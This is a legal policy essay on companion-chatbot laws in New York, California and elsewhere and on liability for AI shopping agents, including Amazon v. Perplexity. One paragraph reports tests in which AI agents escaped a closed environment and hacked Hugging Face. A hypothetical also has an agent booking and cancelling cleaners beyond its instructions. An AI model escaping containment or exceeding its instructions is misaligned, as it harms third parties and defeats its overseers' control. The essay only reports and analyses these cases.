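New York's 2025 law requires companion providers to tell users they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. This applies to adults too, whereas SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, which is unlikely on an app that advertises AI characters.

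These notices prevent deception, but most people who use companion apps know what they are talking to. The Californian committee quotes research by Fraser and colleagues, who concluded that "cognitive awareness of artificiality does not preclude social or affective engagement". Character.AI was already displaying a notice that its characters' words were made up when Sewell Setzer became attached to one of the characters. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study companion chatbots, argued in 2026 that reminding isolated users that their only confidant is not real could hurt them. This is a hypothesis rather than an experimental result, but the benefits of frequent reminders are not much better tested.

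### Breaks and time limits

SB 243 also requires a provider that knows a user is a minor to remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A teenager who talks to a persona for two and a half hours every night would never see this reminder. China's draft rules set the interval at two hours, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

Prompts may have little effect even when users see them. When TikTok tested its time-limit tool, teenagers' average use fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to court documents that NPR reported in 2024.

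SB 1119, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces the reminder with default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. A limit should work better than a reminder, though a child can move to another company's chatbot when time runs out. The limits also apply whatever the child is using the chatbot for. Since a general assistant can be a companion chatbot, time a student spends revising chemistry would count toward them.

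SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminder and the rule on sexual images, and does not delay the deletion. Californian statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so those duties would end six months before their replacements begin. The suicide protocol remains because it protects users of all ages.

### Protocols for suicidal users

New York and California both forbid companies to offer a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires New York's protocol to include a referral to a crisis service and reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements. California's protocol must also aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the provider must publish the protocol's details.

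Search engines and social networks already show helpline numbers, but controlling the chatbot's own reply is new. It matters more than showing the number, because a persona could display a hotline number and then keep agreeing with a user that life is hopeless.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires providers to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they issued crisis referrals, along with their protocols. The reports must not identify users. A rising number of referrals could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms.

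SB 1119 goes further for children. If a provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. A child whose distress comes from abuse at home needs this exception, but the provider has to judge the risk from a chat log.

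Neither state's protocol requires a call to the police. China's draft rules included emergency contacts for elderly users, and the provider would have to alert those contacts to threats to life, health or property. Alerting a contact would intrude on an adult much more than giving them a helpline number.

### What a chatbot may not say to a child

SB 243's rule on sexual content covers images, as well as statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, and could therefore exclude much written role-play. New York's 2026 law also bars outputs that describe such conduct, and SB 1119 bars a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child.

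Both new laws also regulate how the chatbot talks to users, which platform law has never had to do. In California, providers must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or asking for purchases to continue the relationship. These rules fit the evidence on companion apps fairly well, since they would cover many of the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

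Flattery is harder to define. An earlier version of SB 1119 treated validation as sycophantic if its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement. The final text instead bars "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Prosecutors no longer have to connect the flattery to engagement, but the new wording does not cover some of the most harmful sycophancy, such as when an assistant offers no praise but calmly agrees with a boy's plan to cut off all his friends.

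New York's list is broader, and some of it would block harmless uses:

- A provider may not let a chatbot suggest that it is a human character, even a fictional one. A pupil could not interview an imitation of Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson.
- It may not let the chatbot present personal opinions, even if the child asks which of two poems it prefers.
- It may not use personal or health information from an earlier session. A tutor would have to forget each day that a pupil is dyslexic.

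Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify some of this by regulation. The legal standard may matter as much as the wording. California requires reasonable measures, whereas New York prohibits features that generate the listed outputs, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Because a model's replies vary, no provider can guarantee that it will never produce a prohibited one.

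The ban on opinions also looks vulnerable under the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free-speech rights too. The ban on opinions covers even opinions about poetry, which makes it harder to defend than a rule against simulated romance with a child.

### Checking ages

A rule that protects only children requires providers to find out which users are children. New York's 2026 law bars the twelve features unless the provider has checked that the user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses the check must get the version for minors. Providers can take a user's word about age only if the user claims to be under 18. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. They must delete the data immediately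 after the check, except where they need it for legal compliance.

California relies first on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which generally comes from what someone entered when setting up the account. This approach is better for privacy but easier to get around. A provider can also skip age checks by giving everyone the children's protections.

Both states took their methods from social media law. New York's statute refers to the rules under the state's addictive feeds law, and California's fallback is a section of its own feeds law. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul presented New York's chatbot law as building on its feeds law.

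Software that estimates age from a face cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, the most accurate software was off by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs. If these errors followed a bell curve, about 40% of 17-year-olds would appear to be 18 or over. Requiring an estimated age of at least 25 would cut the share of 17-year-olds who pass to 2%, but about 78% of 22-year-olds would then need another form of proof.

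People also avoid the checks. *Do Age Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) studied American states that required age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a rival that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for virtual private networks by 24%. The study could not separate children from adults, so it does not show how many children the laws kept out. But it suggests that strict rules for well-known companion apps could send some users to worse apps.

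ID checks threaten privacy more on chatbots than on most websites, because they can attach a real name to someone's most private conversations. Deletion rules help only if companies follow them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' IDs, some of which had been sent in to appeal decisions about the user's age.

Providers may prefer to exclude children, as Character.AI did for open-ended chat after the lawsuits. SB 1119 makes this attractive because most of its duties apply only to companies that admit children. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), would have kept children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harms. Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would lead to a total ban for minors. Exclusion protects some children, but others lose a patient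 tutor or the only listener available to them at a bad moment.

### Audits and the right to sue

From July 2027, SB 1119 requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the chatbot's "functionality or performance". That wording covers a new model that behaves differently, which the DSA's wording may not cover.

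Independent audits are required from 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption responds to fears about the cost to start-ups. It probably also exempts most dedicated companion apps, so the audits will mainly cover companies such as Google and OpenAI, whose products are less focused on emotional attachment.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 lets a harmed child sue for actual damages, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. A claimant under either law can point to a specific broken duty without first persuading a court that a chatbot is a product, but she must still prove that the violation caused her injury. New York leaves enforcement of both its laws to the attorney general.

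### Where each duty came from

| Duty | Origin | What changed for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | New to platform law | Earlier bot laws dealt mainly with deception in sales and elections |
| Break reminders and time limits | Copied from social media | Little, although a chatbot already stops after each reply |
| Notifications off by default | Copied from laws on feeds | Nothing of substance |
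| Age checks | Copied from laws on feeds and pornography | New York applies them to almost all conversational AI |
| Suicide protocol | Adapted from helpline notices | The provider must also control its own replies |
| Risk assessment and audit | Adapted from laws such as the DSA | A change in the model can trigger a new assessment |
| Public reporting of incidents | Adapted from notice and action | People report a danger, not an item to remove |
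| Limits on flattery, romance and claimed emotions | New | Platform law had no provider's persona to regulate |
| Private right to sue | Consumer law | Claimants can rely on duties specific to chatbots |

The duties copied from platform law are easier to enforce, since anyone can check whether a timer works. The new duties deal more directly with how a chatbot influences people, but regulators will need to run repeated test conversations to enforce them.

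### Plans in London, Brussels and Washington

The British government announced new protections for children on 15 June 2026 and published details on 17 July, but none of them is in force yet. Griffiths, Ofcom's online safety director, summarised them in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (2026). The main measure is a social media ban for under-16s. The government also plans to keep under-18s off chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) reports that ministers intended to put the legislation before Parliament in December and start the ban in spring 2027.

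Ministers already have wider powers than this plan uses. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets them restrict children's access to online services or particular features, including through time limits and curfews. They could use this power against lawful but harmful chatbot features, which their separate power over illegal AI content does not cover. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, doubts that ministers can simply add chatbots to the Online Safety Act, which was designed for social media and search. He is right that the Act's duties would need rewriting, since many depend on content from other users or search results.

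In the EU, the AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act would go further by updating consumer law to cover manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text before it became law. Consumer law applies to traders of any size, so the Digital Fairness Act could cover a small companion app whether or not the app counts as an intermediary.

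The GUARD Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is stricter than the state laws. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for chatbot users and a notice every 30 minutes that the user is talking to AI. It would also create criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. Congress had not enacted it by late October 2026, when Levy described its lawmakers as "doing little to regulate AI".

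### Borrowing from doctors and lawyers instead

Some legal scholars think platform law is the wrong model. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compared online companies with doctors and lawyers. Patients have to reveal sensitive facts to a doctor who knows far more than they do and whose work they cannot easily check, so the law makes the doctor a fiduciary who owes them care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that companies that invite similar trust should owe similar but narrower duties. He also thought such duties would survive a free-speech challenge more easily than ordinary regulation, because the law already limits how professionals may use what clients tell them.

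Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They proposed that a company people trust with their data should not be allowed to use that data, or design its tools, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Because the duty would cover design as well as secrecy, it could apply to a chatbot persona that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

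The comparison fits an assistant better than the social networks Balkin mainly had in mind, because people describe their problems to an assistant privately and get individual advice. A general duty could also cover methods that no legislator has listed, including sycophancy without praise. It would protect lonely adults, whom most of the new restrictions leave out.

Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, and these would often conflict with loyalty to users. A doctor's income does not normally depend on keeping patients talking, whereas a company that sells advertising makes money from users' attention. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would replace stronger measures, such as limits on the business model. Balkin replied that directors must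 obey the law, so a statutory duty to users would take priority over profit. That answers the objection about conflicting legal duties, but a court would still have to decide when showing an advertisement beside a conversation about debt becomes disloyal.

A duty of loyalty raises a further difficulty when applied to chatbots. A provider could interpret loyalty as doing what the user wants, which would reward sycophancy, or as doing what is good for her, which would allow the assistant to overrule her. Specific bans, such as California's rule against discouraging users from taking breaks, are easier to obey and enforce. A duty of loyalty would be most useful for covering manipulation that those bans do not anticipate.

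## When the assistant acts for the user

Most of the new chatbot laws regulate what an assistant says to the person using it. An AI agent also deals with other people and businesses. It can log in to an account, compare offers, place an order or send an email, so its mistakes can hurt someone who has never used the service. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a cleaner for Friday. It books five to be safe and cancels four on Thursday night. She may never find out that the other four cleaners lost a day's pay.

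### Tool, conduct or broker

If the agent is the woman's tool, she made and broke the bookings herself, as if she had clicked through a website. American contract law tends to support this view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, lets software form a contract for someone even if no person reviewed the deal. The AI company Perplexity similarly argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

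The law could instead treat the bookings as the provider's own conduct. The company's model booked five cleaners, which the woman had neither requested nor expected. But nobody at the company knew about the bookings either, so a claim based on fault would have to concern how the company designed or tested the agent.

On a third view, the provider is a broker with duties to both sides. It would have to tell the cleaners that they were dealing with an agent, let them refuse to deal with it, and tell the woman about any commission. Amazon prefers this comparison in public. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company likens shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies.

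Courts can view the same agent differently for different legal purposes. It could be the user's tool under a hacking statute and the provider's defective product in an injury claim.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

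Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. A company that sues must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though she had indicated that the decision was close.

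The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents and the CFAA. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court has interpreted as entering a computer system. Amazon's servers communicated directly with the browser on the user's own computer, never with Perplexity's servers. The statute also concerns access by a person, and the Assistant is not a person. Smith concluded that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", with the Assistant's help.

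Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to cause messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith distinguished the case partly because the earlier judges had assumed there was access without discussing it. That is a weak distinction, since Power's users had also agreed to share its promotion. His stronger argument is that the CFAA is primarily a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities against liability, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

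The court limited its ruling to these facts. It did not decide whether a provider that exercised more control over its agent would be "accessing" a site, or whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as negligence. It did not examine the remaining elements of the CFAA claim, and it left Amazon free to restrict agents through the terms its customers accept.

The first of these open questions matters for agents that don't run on the user's device. At its launch in 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ran a browser on OpenAI's own computers, so websites received requests from the company rather than from the user's laptop. That makes it much harder to argue that only the user has entered a site.

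Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's servers. If Amazon can prove this, it may get the different factual record that Smith left room for.

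Contract law has a drawback for Amazon because the people who clearly accepted its terms are its customers, whom it is unlikely to sue. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity was also bound by the terms or had induced customers to break them. Blocking an agent is simpler if Amazon can detect it. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

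The reasoning about users does not help when an agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to enter. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment and hacked the AI repository Hugging Face. Anthropic's models did something similar after a configuration error gave them real access in what they had been told was a simulation. No customer directed these agents. According to Techdirt, the general view is that the companies probably did not violate the CFAA, because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. The owner of a hacked system would then have to rely on negligence law.

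### Buying a heater

Suppose a man in Lyon tells an agent to buy the cheapest heater that will warm his study. The agent compares three offers, orders a €29 model from a seller outside the EU and pays with his stored card. Two weeks later the thermostat fails, and the heater starts a fire that spreads to his neighbour's flat.

An agent that shops for a user first searches for products. If the agent is part of a very large search engine, the provider's assessment of risks to consumer protection should include how often the agent buys dangerous goods. A provider whose agent checks only a few partner shops has no such duty.

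Next the agent picks a seller. The clearest EU rule on paid ranking is in consumer law, not the DSA. Since 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required companies of any size to clearly disclose payments for a higher position in search results. If the agent shows the man three heaters, its provider must tell him if a seller paid to come first. If it buys one without showing him any, the provider could argue that there were no search results. That reading would reward companies for hiding the alternatives. The directive's general rule against concealing a commercial purpose should still cover a secret commission. But disclosure helps only if he sees it before the purchase, and he may not, because he used an agent to avoid checking the options himself.

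Article 30 of the DSA requires online marketplaces to collect traders' contact details, identity documents and payment details, and to make their best efforts to check them, before letting them sell to EU consumers. Article 31 adds random checks of products against official databases. Small companies are exempt. If the agent bought the heater on a marketplace, the marketplace owes these duties just as it would for a human buyer. If it bought from the seller's own website, nobody owes them, since the agent's provider hosts no listings. The provider could itself become a marketplace if it let sellers upload catalogues and users buy from them in the chat.

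The EU's consumer rights law defines an online marketplace more broadly, as software, operated by or for a trader, that lets consumers conclude distance contracts with other traders. The definition does not mention hosting. An agent that places orders arguably fits it. The agent's provider would then have to tell the man, before he was bound by a contract, how it had ranked the offers and whether the seller was a business. No court appears to have applied the definition this way, but it is the closest existing rule for an agent that buys on other companies' sites.

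Payment raises a problem that platform law does not address. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. That causes no difficulty for a €29 heater. If the agent had spent €290, the man would say that he never agreed to the payment, while the seller would have an order that looked valid. EU payment law generally makes banks refund payments that the customer did not consent to, but it doesn't clearly settle whether consenting to an agent includes consenting to its mistakes. It would often be simpler for him to use his right to return most online purchases within 14 days.

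After the fire, other people who bought the heater need a warning. Under Article 32, a marketplace that learns it has carried offers of an illegal product must inform everyone who bought it there in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. The agent's provider has no such duty when the agent buys on other sites. Yet the agent may have bought the same heater for thousands of people from a dozen shops, and its provider may be the only company with a record of all those purchases.

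The DSA's liability exemptions give the provider little protection. The agent chose the recipient and wrote the order, so the exemption for a mere conduit does not apply, and placing an order is not hosting. Even a marketplace can lose its exemption from consumer-law liability if an average consumer would think it had supplied the product itself. Section 230 also suits purchases poorly. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that it did not protect the rental site HomeAway from a city's ban on processing bookings for unlicensed homes, because the ban concerned transactions rather than published listings.

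The man and his neighbour still need a legal basis for a claim. The manufacturer and the importer are the obvious defendants, but it may not be possible to sue the manufacturer, and there may be no importer. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a marketplace that looked like the supplier can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request. This rule probably doesn't cover an agent that only visits other sites. The neighbour could argue instead that the agent was defective software, because it bought a heater that an official database already listed as dangerous. That would be a new kind of claim, and it would be much weaker if nobody had reported the fault before the purchase.

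American law is no more settled. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for another seller's exploding laptop battery, stressing that Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. The next year, the Texas Supreme Court refused to treat Amazon as the seller in a similar case. An agent that only places an order does less than Amazon did in either case. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open".

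### Whether agents free users from platforms

Agents could weaken the control that large platforms have over their users. Techdirt observes that Amazon designs its store to make people buy more than they came for, and that this doesn't affect an agent that buys only toilet paper. When Amazon sued it, Perplexity said that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). An agent can also compare several shops, which a single shop has little reason to do. EFF supported Perplexity in court, and Smith wrote that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

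Amazon argues that agents serve its customers badly. In its letter to Perplexity of 31 October 2025, for example, it complains that Comet did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The Ninth Circuit found the evidence of such harm weak, and a shopper who dislikes the results can stop using the agent. Amazon's security objection is more serious. According to the letter, Perplexity's terms allow it to collect passwords and payment details, though Perplexity says that credentials stay on the user's device. Amazon also has a competing product. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon put its own AI shopping assistant into its search bar by default.

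The opposing argument is that users would only exchange one gatekeeper for another. A shopper who distrusts Amazon's first result can scroll down, but if an agent buys the heater, the shopper never sees the other sellers. Sellers would then compete to be the agent's choice, perhaps by paying to be chosen. If most people relied on two or three agents, the companies behind them could decide which shops survived, and outsiders would find it harder to see how they did it.

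If users pay for an agent by subscription and can easily take their preferences to a rival, its provider has good reason to make it serve them well, for example by finding them a cheap and safe heater. The provider has less reason to do so if sellers pay it and users would find it hard to leave behind years of stored memory.

Retailers disagree about how much access to give agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). If every agent needs each retailer's permission, as Amazon's comparison with delivery apps implies, Meta and OpenAI can negotiate for it more easily than a start-up can. A rule requiring that permission could therefore leave only the largest agents, making the fear of a new gatekeeper more realistic. Treating the agent as the user's tool keeps the market more open but gives shops less say over the software that visits them.

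### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. It covers only a fixed list of core platform services. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the list includes online search engines but not generative AI. It also includes virtual assistants, defined as software that processes questions or tasks and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A shopping agent fits this category better than it fits the search engine category.

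The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these thresholds:

- **Size:** annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same core service in at least three member states.
- **Reach:** at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year established there.
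- **Durability:** that reach in each of the last three financial years.

OpenAI is large enough, because investors have valued it at several times the €75 billion threshold. As a search engine, ChatGPT would also have enough users, since its business users include companies whose websites it indexes. However, it must have enough users for three years, and its search feature launched in late 2024, so its first three full years would end in December 2027. If the Commission treated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, it could count everyone who used the chat, which became popular earlier. But the business users would then be developers who make their services available through ChatGPT, and it would be harder to reach 10,000 of those in the EU three years running.

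After a market investigation, the Commission can designate a company that falls short of the thresholds but has comparable power. It can also impose a smaller set of duties on a company that is expected to gain a lasting position soon. A company that meets the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption.

Designation would fill one of the gaps in the heater case. The DMA's definition of ranking applies even if a service presents only one result, so it could cover a choice the agent made without showing it to the man. The provider could still earn commissions, but it could not favour its own products and would have to apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to everyone else's.

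The DMA already requires Amazon, as a marketplace operator, to give EU users and third parties they authorise continuous access to the data those users generate there. An agent could use this right to read a customer's order history, but not to place an order.
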